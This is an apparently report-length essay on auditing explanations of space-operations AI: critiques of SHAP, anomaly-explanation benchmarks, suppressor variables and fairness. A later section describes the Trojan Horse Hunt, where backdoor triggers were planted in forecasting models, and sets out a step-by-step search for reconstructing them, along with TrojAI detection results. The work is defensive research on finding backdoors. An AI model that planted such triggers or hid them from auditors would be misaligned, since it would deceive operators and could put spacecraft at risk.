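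Suppose the heater is on and there is sunlight. The forecast is 1, and it would also be 1 without sunlight. To calculate the Shapley values, the method averages over any input that is not yet known, treating its two values as equally likely. The average forecast is 0.75 over all four combinations, 1 when only the heater's state is known, and 1.25 when only the sunlight is known.

| Order | Added by heater | Added by sunlight |
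|---|---|---|
| Heater first, then sunlight | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sunlight first, then heater | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The heater gets zero credit, although it guarantees the forecast by itself, and the sunlight gets all of it. Létoffé and colleagues show that this can also happen in models whose outputs vary smoothly, so sudden jumps in the output are not the cause.

An earlier paper, *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), examined how common such cases are by checking all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off inputs. It calls an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in at least one case for 61.7 per cent of the functions, and ranked highest of all in at least one case for 1.9 per cent. The problem is less common when measured across individual cases, of which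 each function has 16. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in about 10 per cent of these cases and ranked highest in about 0.2 per cent.

The scores have a reasonable defence. They measure how the expected output changes as the inputs become known, not which inputs guarantee the output. The heater's score of zero is correct because two effects cancel. An input that the critics call irrelevant may also matter to an engineer. In Marques-Silva and Huang's main example, an alarm sounds if input 1 is off and exactly one of the other three is on. When all four are off, input 1 is irrelevant by their definition, because the other three already guarantee that there is no alarm. But if input 1 were on, turning on one of the others would no longer trigger the alarm, so an engineer who wanted to know how close the system was to an alarm would care about input 1.

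The examples also treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is far from true of a spacecraft. Still, the critics are right that most readers will take a score of zero to mean that an input did not matter, which is false in the heater example. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence of SHAP, that it has contributed to important discoveries and that researchers have cited it more than 34,000 times, but as they reply, popularity does not establish rigour.

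The critics want to keep Shapley values but change what they measure. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) replaces the average output with a test. A group of inputs gets 1 if holding them fixed guarantees the same or nearly the same output, and 0 otherwise. In the heater example, the heater now scores 1 and the sunlight scores 0. These scores would suit an auditor who wanted to know which inputs were enough to produce an alarm.

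Proving the guarantee for a large model is hard. *Shapley Revisited (2025)* accepts the criticism of SHAP but notes that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no score that always separates relevant inputs from irrelevant ones can be fast to compute in general. For complex models, the critics' program, nuSHAP, avoids this problem by checking only a sample of inputs, so its guarantee covers only that sample. With continuous telemetry, someone also has to decide how close two readings must be to count as the same.

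Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 prediction tasks. On a scale from 0 for completely different rankings to 1 for identical ones, the average overlap was 0 for images of handwritten digits, 0.37 for census data and 0.84 for a small data set about flowers. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong given the 0.84. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, because the two tools are used to answer different questions, but it does show that an engineer who chose the wrong tool for a question could get a very different answer.

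### A benchmark for time-series anomalies

The theory cannot show how often explanations of real anomaly detectors go wrong. The most relevant recent measurements come from computer storage, not from spacecraft. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) presents SHAD, a benchmark of 215 recordings from storage clusters. Each recording covers 18 hours and has 171 channels, sampled once a minute. The researchers caused faults on purpose by disconnecting disks, cutting or slowing servers' network links, and killing storage programs, so they knew which channels belonged to the affected parts.

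The researchers tested 18 detectors and examined three of the best more closely. One reconstructs the normal signal, one predicts the next reading, and one compares each stretch of data with typical patterns. For each detector, the researchers ranked the channels by how much they contributed to the anomaly score and checked whether the channels affected by the anomaly ranked near the top. The rankings were almost indistinguishable from random ones, even though the detectors were good at detecting anomalies.

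Results were worst for disk faults, which affected between 4 and 12 channels on average. They were best when several storage programs failed at once, but those failures affected about 140 of the 171 channels, so a random guess would be right about four times in five. A single disk fault affected about four channels, so a random guess would be right about once in 43 attempts. Finding the affected channels is harder in that case, and more useful to an engineer looking for a fault.

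These results measure how well channel contributions identify the cause of a fault, not how faithfully they describe the detector's computation. The contributions are part of the detector's own calculation, so they may describe the score accurately and still lead an engineer to the wrong component. If a disk fails, other channels may react more strongly than the disk's own, and a detector will respond to those. The benchmark labels only the channels of the parts researchers deliberately broke, so a detector gets no credit for flagging knock-on effects in other channels. The SHAD results suggest that even exact channel contributions, such as those of the simple detector ECOD, may not identify the cause.

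Stanzione and colleagues did not test LIME, CoMTE or Shapley values, so their results do not show that PINEBERRY's explanations would do as badly. A similar test on the CATS data could show whether they would. PINEBERRY's team would also need a separate test of faithfulness, such as changing the named channels to realistic normal values and checking whether the alarm clears. If the explanation named the wrong channel but changing that channel cleared the alarm, the fault would lie with the detector. If changing it had no effect, the explanation would be suspect.

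The benchmark also tested whether large language models could explain the anomalies. The researchers gave five models each recording as a set of statistics, a plot or a written description, and asked them to name at least one affected channel. On average the models were right 1 or 2 per cent of the time, depending on the format, and the best model was right 4 per cent of the time. Most models reported an anomaly in almost every recording, including the normal ones. Telling them that an anomaly was present raised their accuracy at naming channels by only about seven percentage points on average. The models had no special training and answered in a single attempt, so a purpose-built system might do much better, but a fluent description of a fault is still poor evidence that a model has found it.

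### Highlighted passages in summaries

Removing the source passages that PINEBERRY's summary service highlights is more natural than removing telemetry, because a mission report with one paragraph missing is still readable. The service's other method relies on attention weights, which are only one part of the model's calculation. A language model processes text in many layers, and information from different passages has already mixed by the later ones, so a large weight on a passage does not prove that a claim in the summary came from it.

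Removal can also miss important passages when a document repeats information. If two paragraphs of a report both state that a reaction wheel failed in March, removing either one leaves the summary unchanged, so both could score zero even though the summary depends on having one of them. Removing them together would reveal this. Shapley values would more sensibly give each paragraph half the credit, but calculating them takes many more runs of a model that is already slow to explain.

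The model may also have learned a fact in training. PINEBERRY's published example is about the Earth's place in the solar system, which any large language model could describe without a source. Removing the relevant passage might not change the summary, and a passage that fully supports a sentence may have had little influence on it. Details of a particular mission make a better test because they are unlikely to be in the model's training data. An engineer could change a battery temperature in one passage of the report from 31 to 41 degrees and ask for a new summary. If the summary now gives 41, the figure came from that passage, and if it still gives 31, the figure came from somewhere else, perhaps a table later in the report.

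Faithfulness matters less to a reader who only wants to check the summary. If a highlighted passage states that the wheel failed in March, the reader has confirmed that claim, whether or not the model used the passage to write it. It is harder for an auditor to establish whether the model relies on its sources at all. Changing facts in a document and checking whether the summary changes too gives more convincing evidence of this than highlighting passages.

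## What it would take to show that a prediction rests on relevant and fair factors

Even when an explanation accurately describes a detector, an auditor has to decide whether the inputs it lists are good reasons for an alarm. PINEBERRY's team did not define "relevant" or "fair" and set no pass mark. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) see this fault across the whole field in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. LIME's inventors never defined which inputs LIME ought to highlight, so in practice an input counted as important if LIME highlighted it. Haufe and colleagues want developers to first find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal requirement, and only then design a method and test it on cases with known answers.

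### Six requirements for an audit

Reaction wheels are a good test case. A reaction wheel is a spinning disc inside a satellite, and when a motor speeds it up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels*, explain that changes in bearing friction usually precede a failure, and that wheel failures compromised the Kepler and Dawn missions. To audit a detector of friction faults, an agency would need six things, in this order:

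1. A written list of admissible factors. The wheel's manufacturer and the operations engineers would record which measurements may influence an alarm, and how. They should do so before anyone sees an explanation, because afterwards they could find a plausible reason for almost any input.
2. A faithful measure of reliance. The AI engineers would have to show that their explanation method finds the inputs a detector uses, on detectors for which they already know the answer.
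3. Tests that change one factor and keep the physics consistent. The manufacturer is best placed to run these, because it has simulators and can test wheels on the ground.
4. Coverage of operating conditions. Mission planners know how much time the satellite will spend in eclipse, in manoeuvres and in each pointing mode.
5. A threshold for failure. The agency's product assurance staff, who check quality independently of the developers, would decide how much reliance on an inadmissible factor is too much.
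6. A second check by other means. A separate team would test the detector without explanations, for example on recordings from another year or another satellite.

PINEBERRY's services mainly address the second requirement, and CoMTE's borrowed curves partly address the third. The operations engineers who reviewed the anomaly reports could probably have listed the admissible factors, but Kotowski and colleagues do not report asking them to.

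Space engineers already use thresholds for test scores. ECSS offers a rule of thumb based on the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct, $P$, with the share of events caught, $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

ECSS considers a score above 0.9 very good and says developers should discard a model that scores below 0.8, though it adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. The best detector in the tests on ESA's Mission 1 data scores 0.72, with 83 per cent of its alarms correct and 63 per cent of events caught. Applied literally, the rule would exclude this detector before anyone asked for an explanation. An auditor would need a similar threshold for how much a model relies on a given factor, such as a limit on how far a change in heat alone may move the anomaly score.

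### What "relevant" can mean

Take an invented detector that uses two measurements, the wheel's motor current and its temperature. The motor draws more current when friction rises. Suppose that heat also raises the current, and that heat has nothing to do with the fault. If all quantities are measured as departures from their usual level, then

$$\text{current}=\text{fault}+\text{heat},\qquad \text{temperature}=\text{heat}$$

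The best possible detector subtracts the temperature from the current, which leaves exactly the fault. With a fault of 2 and heat of 3, the current is 5, the temperature is 3 and the output is 2. An attribution method that describes this calculation correctly gives the current a score of +5 and the temperature −3. The temperature's score is more than half the size of the current's, although the temperature carries no information about the fault by itself. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

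Whether the temperature is "relevant" depends on the definition. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, separate several meanings by asking what would make an input irrelevant. An input could be irrelevant because the model's output never depends on it, because it is statistically independent of the outcome, because it adds nothing once the other inputs are known, or because intervening on it would not affect the outcome. Here is how the two measurements fare:

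| An input is relevant if | Motor current | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Changing its reading changes the detector's output | Yes | Yes |
| It is associated with the fault when taken alone | Yes | No |
| It adds information about the fault once the other input is known | Yes | Yes |
| Changing it would change the fault itself | No | No |

The high current in the last row is a symptom of friction, so reducing it would not repair the bearing. Telemetry consists largely of symptoms, and an auditor who accepted only predictions based on causes would reject almost every anomaly detector.

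Requiring each input to be associated with the fault on its own is also too strict. Suppose a heater is faulty whenever its actual state differs from its commanded state. If operators command it on half the time and faults are equally likely whether it is commanded on or off, neither state alone helps predict a fault, but the two together identify every fault. Raskutti and colleagues use the same pattern to show that an input can be independent of the outcome and still be indispensable. Martin and Haufe (2026) also accept in *cc-Shapley* that judging inputs one at a time is not enough.

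Explanation methods differ in which of these meanings they can test. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) covers conditional feature importance, which scrambles an input but preserves its links to the other inputs. A non-zero score shows that the input adds information about the outcome beyond what the others provide, but not that it is associated with the outcome by itself. The list of admissible factors must therefore state each input's role. For the invented detector, the list could allow the temperature to correct the current for heat but not to raise an alarm by itself.

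### A good detector with a suspicious explanation

A cruder detector could use only the current. For the same wheel, its explanation would assign +5 to the current and 0 to the temperature. An auditor who believes that heat is no reason for a friction alarm would prefer this explanation. But on a healthy wheel with heat of 3, the cruder detector outputs 3 and the original detector outputs 0. If the alarm sounds above 1.5, the auditor would have approved the detector that raises false alarms when healthy wheels are warm.

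Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and common versions of Shapley values can all assign importance to suppressors. A counterfactual in CoMTE's style could be especially confusing. Suppose a normal hour in the archive has a current of 4 and a temperature of 4. Copying either channel into the faulty hour lowers the output from 2 to 1 and clears the alarm. The alarm would therefore not have sounded if the temperature reading alone had been higher, but warming the wheel would not clear it, because the current would rise too.

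Readable models have the same problem, which weakens Rudin's case a little. Anyone can follow "current minus temperature", but only someone who knows that heat raises the current can tell why temperature is subtracted. Tests of faithfulness do not help either. Removing the temperature makes the detector worse, so an explanation that ranks temperature highly passes, as it should, because it describes the detector correctly. The mistake happens when a reader infers from "the detector uses temperature" that the detector treats heat as a sign of a fault.

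Suppressors are not exotic. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues estimate a wheel's friction torque $f$ from its spin rate $\omega$ and motor current $I$:

$$f=J\frac{d\omega}{dt}-K_T I$$

Here $J$ is the wheel's inertia and $K_T$ converts current into torque. The wheel's acceleration mostly reflects how the satellite needs to turn, so by itself it reveals little about friction. Engineers still need it to estimate friction from the current, because much of the current goes into accelerating the wheel. Nobody knows how often learned detectors use less obvious inputs in a similar way. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the practical effect of suppressors is hard to estimate and probably varies by field, and recommends simulations with realistic data and known answers.

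Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) have a good reply to the critics. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, they argue that scores can describe either a particular model or the patterns in its data, and that the right choice depends on the use. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set applicants' most important features to average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by scores true to the model. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes determining the response, and they found more of the 40 genes by using scores true to the data. They think that most users of explanations want to know about the model.

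On this view, −3 is the correct score for temperature. It is also useful because it reveals a weakness that an explanation without temperature would leave out. If the temperature sensor sticks at its usual level, the better detector can no longer correct for heat and will raise the same false alarms as the cruder one.

The choice of method makes a large difference even in such a small example. Suppose the fault and the heat are independent and vary in the same way. Someone who knows only that the current is 5 should guess that half of it comes from the fault, so the best estimate of the fault is 2.5. Someone who knows only the temperature should guess zero, and someone who knows both can work out that the fault is 2. Averaging over the two orders gives the second row of the table:

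| Shapley method | Current | Temperature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to the model | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| True to the data | +2.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Causal version (cc-Shapley) | +2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |

The last row uses the method Martin and Haufe propose. When it measures the effect of one input, it treats the other inputs as if someone had set them by hand. Setting the current by hand breaks its link with heat, so the temperature no longer gives any information about the fault and scores zero. The scores also no longer add up to the output. Martin and Haufe give the example of a blood-sugar test for diabetes taken after breakfast. Ordinary Shapley values count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because it offers another explanation for high blood sugar. Their method gives breakfast a score of zero, but it needs a correct diagram of what causes what. Engineers could draw one for a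 wheel, but probably not for thousands of telemetry channels.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a remedy, PatternLocal, that does not need the diagram. PatternLocal starts from an explanation such as LIME's and checks how each input varies with the explained output in similar training cases. In the wheel example, the temperature does not vary with the output, so its score falls to zero. PatternLocal needs enough training cases near the one it explains, and there may be none for a rare fault.

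An auditor should probably ask for two sets of scores. Scores that are true to the model show which sensors the detector depends on, and scores from cc-Shapley or PatternLocal show which inputs carry information about the fault.

### Changing one factor without breaking the physics

A direct test can show whether the detector uses temperature well. The tester raises the heat by 1, which raises the measured current and temperature by 1 each. The better detector's output does not change, while the cruder detector's output rises by 1. The test would also expose a detector that had learned to treat hot days as a sign of failure. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) warns that explanation methods do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, an outside factor that affects both the inputs and the outcome.

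Raising only the temperature reading is a different test. It lowers the better detector's output by 1 and shows the effect of sensor drift, not of a warm day. Both tests are worth running, but a report that called both "changing the temperature" would mislead its readers.

Keeping the physics consistent takes more work on a real wheel. If friction rises, the motor must draw more current or the wheel must slow down, so editing only one of these curves would create impossible telemetry, which could set off the detector. A simulator avoids this because it calculates every measurement from the same equations. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues trained and tested their detector on labelled faults from a simulator built by Thales Alenia Space. In one kind of fault, friction increases by the same amount at every speed, and in another it increases with speed. Healthy wheels in the simulator also show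 sudden changes in friction, which can happen when oil collects in small pockets, so an audit should include these harmless changes. In tests on simulated data only, the detector was right about 95 per cent of the time and gave false positives in fewer than 3 per cent of cases.

Without a simulator, engineers can write down some rules that altered telemetry must obey. Patil, Ji and Aydin (2026), in *Physics-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Large-Scale Multivariate Time Series*, did this for a model that predicts bursts of energetic particles from the Sun, which can damage satellites. The model uses three channels that count protons above 10, 50 and 100 million electronvolts. A lower-energy channel should never read less than a higher-energy one, since every proton above 50 million electronvolts is also above 10 million. They also try to keep each value within its historical range and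 changing smoothly over time. Compared with DiCE, a general-purpose method without these rules, their counterfactuals were more than 80 per cent closer to the original signal and took nearly half the time to produce. Such rules are weaker than a simulator, because a wheel's current and speed could both stay within their usual ranges and still be impossible in combination.

Tests on real hardware have a different limitation, because runs with and without a fault may also differ in other ways. In *FactoryBench* (2026), researchers recorded industrial machines with and without a fault, starting each run under the same conditions. The machines never repeated a movement exactly, so the researchers made several faulty runs and kept the one that best matched the healthy run up to the moment of the fault. Wheel manufacturers would have to choose between these approximate pairs and simulated pairs,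 which can differ only in the fault but may not match the wheel in orbit. A sensible audit would therefore use many simulated tests and a few physical ones.

### What "fair" can mean for a spacecraft

Nobody can treat a reaction wheel unjustly, but a detector can work better on one wheel than on another. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness differ in the kind of irrelevance they demand. Let $A$ be the group, such as which wheel a recording comes from, $Y$ the true state and $\hat{Y}$ the model's output. Demographic parity requires the output to be independent of the group. Equalised odds requires this only among cases with the same true state:

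$$\text{demographic parity: } \hat{Y}\perp A,\qquad \text{equalised odds: } \hat{Y}\perp A \mid Y$$

Suppose an old wheel is faulty in 100 of 1,000 recordings and a new one in 10 of 1,000. A detector catches 90 per cent of the faults on each wheel and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the healthy recordings.

| | Old wheel | New wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 9 | about 10 |
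| Total alarms | 99 | about 19 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 91% | just under half |

The detector satisfies equalised odds. It violates demographic parity, as it should, because the old wheel is faulty more often. But an alarm about the new wheel has only an even chance of being real. To make alarms equally trustworthy on both wheels, the developers would have to accept different detection rates or different false-alarm rates. An audit for "fair factors" cannot settle which standard to use, because the detector could use the same factors for both wheels. Somebody has to choose, and equalised odds is a reasonable standard for units and operating modes.

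In Earth observation, fairness could mean that a model finds ships or fires equally well in every region. For ship detection, the most important figure is the share of real ships the model misses in each sea. PINEBERRY's ship-detection service can produce maps for both ships and open water, but an auditor can only use them to investigate a missed ship after learning from another source that a ship was there. Every map for a detected ship could correctly highlight the hull while the model missed half the wooden boats off one coast. Kotowski and colleagues do not report detection rates by region. The evidence would have to come from enough labelled images of each region to compare those rates.

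In scheduling, the groups are customers. Changing only the customer's name on a request should not affect whether the scheduler accepts it. This is easy to test, but another input could stand in for the name. If only one customer uses a particular ground station, the scheduler could disadvantage that customer without using the name. Raskutti and colleagues describe a check for such proxies, which tests whether an input reveals anything about the group that the other inputs do not.

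Certificates like those from Khan's scheduler would not reveal this kind of unfairness by themselves. Each one could correctly give a full memory or a missed contact as the reason a request failed, even if one customer's requests failed twice as often as another's. An operator would have to count acceptances by customer and then use the certificates to find out why the counts differed. Some differences would be legitimate, because a customer may have paid for priority or be fighting a wildfire, and what is fair in those cases depends on the contracts rather than on engineers' judgment.

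### A bias towards one reaction wheel

A study of real telemetry shows how an explanation can uncover a difference between units, and how hard it can be to interpret. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the University of Bologna, Thales Alenia Space and ESA, examines a detector for the four reaction wheels of an ESA Earth observation satellite. Each wheel has four telemetry channels, and the detector takes in 16 successive readings from all 16 channels. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, here to 256 numbers, and then tries to reconstruct it. It learned only from normal data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

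The researchers call their explanations peepholes. They produce them from the layer that computes the 256 numbers:

1. Reduce the information entering the layer to the 50 numbers that matter most to its calculation.
2. Sort many examples into 50 clusters according to those numbers. An example can belong partly to several clusters.
3. Use examples with known labels to work out what share of each cluster has each label, such as "wheel 2" or "sudden step".
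4. For a new alarm, average these shares, giving more weight to the clusters it fits best.

The result is $p=Ud$, where $d$ lists how strongly the alarm belongs to each cluster and $U$ holds the share of each label in each cluster. The calculation takes so little computing power that the researchers think a satellite could run it on board.

They tested it on five kinds of artificial fault, including added noise, a constant offset and a single spike. Detection was close to perfect, with AUC values from 0.97 to 1. AUC is the probability that a random faulty example gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. But when a fault affected only one wheel, the peepholes pointed to the first wheel, RW0, far too often. Most of this bias came from offsets, steps and a fault that altered the signal's frequencies. For noise and spikes, the peepholes easily identified the right wheel.

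Capelli and colleagues attribute the bias to the autoencoder. They may be right, but the peephole method could also produce it. Suppose one cluster mixes faults from all four wheels, with 28 per cent from RW0 and 24 per cent from each of the others. If the method names the wheel with the largest share, it will assign every alarm in that cluster to RW0 and be wrong 72 per cent of the time, so a small imbalance would look like a strong bias. The autoencoder might also hold information about the wheel that the peephole loses when it reduces the data to 50 numbers.

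The detection scores cannot rule out bias between wheels because Capelli and colleagues do not report a score for each wheel. When the four wheels have equally many faulty examples, the overall AUC is the average of the four wheels' AUCs. An overall AUC of 0.97 could therefore mean 0.97 on every wheel, or 1 on three wheels and 0.88 on the fourth. Where the overall AUC is 1, detection must be almost equally good on all four, so any bias would be in which wheel is blamed for the fault, not in whether the fault is detected.

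A few further tests would help to locate the bias:

- Report the share of faults caught on each wheel at the threshold the satellite would use. A difference would show that the detector itself is uneven.
- Train a separate classifier to identify the wheel from the same 256 numbers. If it succeeds, the autoencoder has kept the information and the peephole has lost it. The researchers avoided such a classifier because it would be opaque and might be too heavy for a satellite, but neither objection matters much for an audit on the ground.
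- Swap the positions of the wheels in the input and train the autoencoder again. If the bias stays with the first position, it comes from the method or the network's design and not from anything unusual about RW0.

The answer matters to operators even if detection is equally good on every wheel. A satellite needs at least three wheels to fully control its orientation, and many carry a fourth as a spare. If a fault on wheel 2 leads operators to switch off RW0, the satellite loses a healthy wheel and has to rely on the faulty one.

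The peepholes raised a question that an excellent overall test score would have hidden, which is a point in favour of explanations. Separate scores for each wheel might have raised it too, and would have been easier to interpret. The researchers also applied the method to one real anomaly that experts had found in the data. The peepholes indicated an offset or a step, which matched the telemetry, but a single case cannot establish how reliable the method is.

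### What 300 clean explanations establish

Even with a good list of admissible factors and a faithful explanation method, an auditor can read only a sample of the explanations. If 300 randomly chosen explanations contain no inadmissible factor, the 3/p rule for tests without a failure gives 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of outputs rest on one. A detector that produces an output every ten minutes produces 52,560 a year, so about 525 outputs a year could still rest on an inadmissible factor.

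To show that fewer than one output a year rests on a bad factor, the auditor would need about 158,000 clean explanations, or three years of output. The auditor must also recognise every bad factor. If the explanation method and the reader together miss half of them, 300 clean explanations show only that at most 2 per cent of outputs, or about 1,050 a year, rest on a bad factor.

Random sampling is weakest in unusual conditions. Suppose a satellite spends 2 per cent of its time in a special pointing mode. A random sample of 300 explanations will contain about six from that mode. If all six are clean, the share of outputs in that mode that rest on a bad factor could still be as high as 39 per cent:

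$$(1-p)^6=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.39$$

The auditor could instead take 300 explanations from each mode, or 3,000 for ten modes. Reading them at two minutes each would take 100 hours, which is reasonable for a satellite. But the auditor would have to repeat this after each retraining, and the German control centre retrains some of its models every day.

A sample of alarms also leaves out the faults that the detector missed. PINEBERRY's service explains each alarm, but a missed fault raises no alarm and so gets no explanation. To cover misses, the auditor has to include periods without alarms in the sample and know from other evidence which of them contained a fault.

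Automated tests scale much better than reading explanations. Once engineers have a simulator and a written limit on how far the anomaly score may move, a computer can raise the heat in 158,000 simulated recordings and list every case over the limit. The auditor can then spend the 100 hours reading the explanations of those cases.

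## Audits of models with known hidden faults

When an auditor reads 300 explanations of a working detector and finds nothing wrong, nobody can check the result, because nobody knows what faults the detector has. Researchers therefore plant faults in models and ask people or programs to find them. They can then count how many faults an audit finds and how often it reports one that isn't there. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

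### ESA's Trojan Horse Hunt

ESA tried this kind of audit on telemetry forecasting models in a public competition, the Trojan Horse Hunt, between May and August 2025. PINEBERRY's team organised it, and *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy et al., 2026) reports the results. A trojan is a hidden fault that stays inactive until the model's input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In this competition, a model that received its trigger would repeat that pattern in its forecast. An attacker could use such a fault to make the model predict events that will not happen. In the organisers' worst case, the spacecraft would repeatedly enter safe mode, a protective state in which it suspends normal work.

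The task imitated a security check on a retrained forecaster before it goes into use. The organisers trained a clean model on 14 years of telemetry from three channels of ESA's Mission 1, then trained it further to make 45 new versions. They planted a different trigger in each of 44 of these by including altered telemetry in the extra training. The remaining version was a control with no trigger, which puzzled many teams.

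| Competitors had | Competitors did not have |
|---|---|
| The clean telemetry and the clean model | The altered telemetry |
| All 45 retrained models, including their internal numbers | The shapes of the triggers |
| The trigger's length: 75 readings, or twelve and a half hours | The delay before a model reacted |
| The general effect: a copy of the trigger in the forecast | The way the organisers had planted the triggers |

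Withholding the altered telemetry was realistic. Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* that an auditor may not have permission to see the retraining data, or that a subcontractor may have trained the model. Ordinary accuracy checks help little because a faulty model forecasts almost exactly like the clean one until the trigger appears.

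Competitors had to submit the trigger itself, reading by reading. The organisers scored each answer with

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{225}\sum_{i=1}^{225}\min\left(\frac{|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{r},\,1\right)$$

where $y_i$ is a true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the competitor's value, and $r$ is the trigger's range, counted so that it includes zero. There are 225 values because the trigger has 75 readings in each of three channels. If a trigger runs from 0 to 0.05 and an answer is off by 0.01 everywhere, the error is 0.2. The final score was the average over 30 of the models, and the other 15 gave competitors feedback along the way.

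A submission of only zeros scored 0.173 on a scale that runs to 1, where lower is better. It scored this well because 17 of the 30 triggers affected only one channel, so zero was the right answer for at least two thirds of their values. The organisers' own method scored 0.150, and the winner, who competed as AmbrosM, scored 0.044. Only half of the 217 teams beat the all-zero submission, and 34 per cent beat the organisers' method, many of them by reusing a program that another competitor had shared. That program scored just under 0.1 but missed four triggers completely, so an auditor who relied on it would have had no reason to reject those four models.

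The scoring also penalized false alarms on the control. The control's true trigger is zero everywhere, so almost any other value counts as a full error. Reporting a trigger across all three channels would have added 0.033 to the final score, three quarters of the winner's total error. However, one sound model is too few to measure how often a method raises false alarms.

### How the winner searched

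The winning method takes advantage of the fact that a trigger reproduces itself. Let $X$ be ordinary telemetry, $f$ the suspect model and $\delta$ a candidate trigger. The model's response to the candidate is

$$G(\delta)=f(X+\delta)-f(X)$$

For the true trigger $T$, $G(T)$ is close to $T$. A wrong candidate usually gets a weak response or one with a different shape. An empty candidate also reproduces itself, since adding nothing changes nothing, so the search has to reward strong responses as well as matching ones. AmbrosM's program worked like this:

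1. Try 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, in different channels and positions. Keep the one with the strongest response relative to the mismatch between response and candidate.
2. Stretch, shift or smooth the shape slightly, and keep any change that improves the score.
3. Use the model's internal numbers to calculate how to adjust every reading for a better score.
4. Replace the candidate with the model's response to it, and repeat.
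5. Set any channel that barely responds to zero.

This method searches over inputs and uses no attributions. The organisers expected some of the best entries to compare explanations or the internal numbers of the clean and retrained models, but none of the leading solutions they describe did so. The organisers do not know whether competitors tried these methods without success or never tried them. The competition is therefore only weak evidence against explanations, though it is good evidence for searching.

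The search was also easier because competitors knew the trigger's length and that the model would copy it. AmbrosM further assumed that a person had designed the shapes, although a few teams reconstructed a random, rapid oscillation that nobody could have guessed. AmbrosM's program took 13 hours for 45 models with three channels each, while the runner-up's took about one hour and scored 0.051. The organisers expect such methods to scale badly when the trigger's length is unknown or the delay varies. The test $G(T)\approx T$ would not work if a trojan did something other than copy its trigger.

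Finding a trigger doesn't prove that someone attacked the model. Kotowski and colleagues point out that the pattern may be a legitimate new sequence of commands, and that the forecast may show the spacecraft's proper reaction to it. They therefore asked for the trigger's shape instead of a yes or no. An operations engineer can judge whether the curve makes sense, and anyone can check the claim by adding the curve to normal telemetry and running the model. This makes a reconstructed trigger a useful explanation, much like a CoMTE counterfactual.

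### Comparing explanations before and after retraining

PINEBERRY's forecasting service addresses the same threat by checking whether the ShapTS scores change after retraining, but Kotowski and colleagues had no real cases for calibrating this check. The competition's models could help calibrate it, since they use the same data set and the same kind of forecaster. The team could run the check on the 44 faulty models and on a larger number of harmless retrainings. By the 3/p rule, 60 harmless retrainings without an alert would support a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. The competition paper does not report such a test.

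The comparison may do poorly because a faulty model behaves almost like the clean one on ordinary telemetry. Its attributions may hardly change unless the explained sample contains the trigger. The sample in the service's demonstration contained the abnormal peaks. An auditor without the altered data may have no such sample, whereas the winning search creates its own.

Experiments on other kinds of model suggest that the idea could still work. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. One team studied agents that move through a simulated world containing lava. The team measured how sensitive each agent's decisions were to each part of an ordinary scene with no trigger in it, then trained a classifier on these measurements from agents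 known to be sound or faulty. The classifier separated new sound agents from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.99. In another version of the world, it achieved an AUC of 0.98 without any adjustment.

So attributions can contain traces of a fault even when the trigger is absent. But the classifier had to learn from known cases, which PINEBERRY lacked, and the scores went to a program rather than a person. Across the whole programme, Reese and colleagues judge that searching for the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew larger.

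They also found that models develop "natural" trojans by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An auditor who wants to know whether a detector relies on eclipses is looking for this kind of shortcut, although it would be a false positive for someone looking only for attacks.

### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

Confirming a suspected shortcut is much easier than discovering one that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using image models trained to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. An engineer who suspects the tag can generate explanations for images that contain it and check whether they highlight it. Without that suspicion, the engineer may never examine an explanation for an image that contains the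 tag.

For hand X-rays with the tag, the attribution maps highlighted it, and their similarity to an ideal map was between 0.65 and 0.81, where unrelated images score close to zero. The maps were unreliable for the blur, and for images without the tag they did not clearly show that the model was faulty. They also raised false alarms. When a sound model that did not use the tag received a hand X-ray containing it, the similarity to the same ideal map was still between 0.46 and 0.61.

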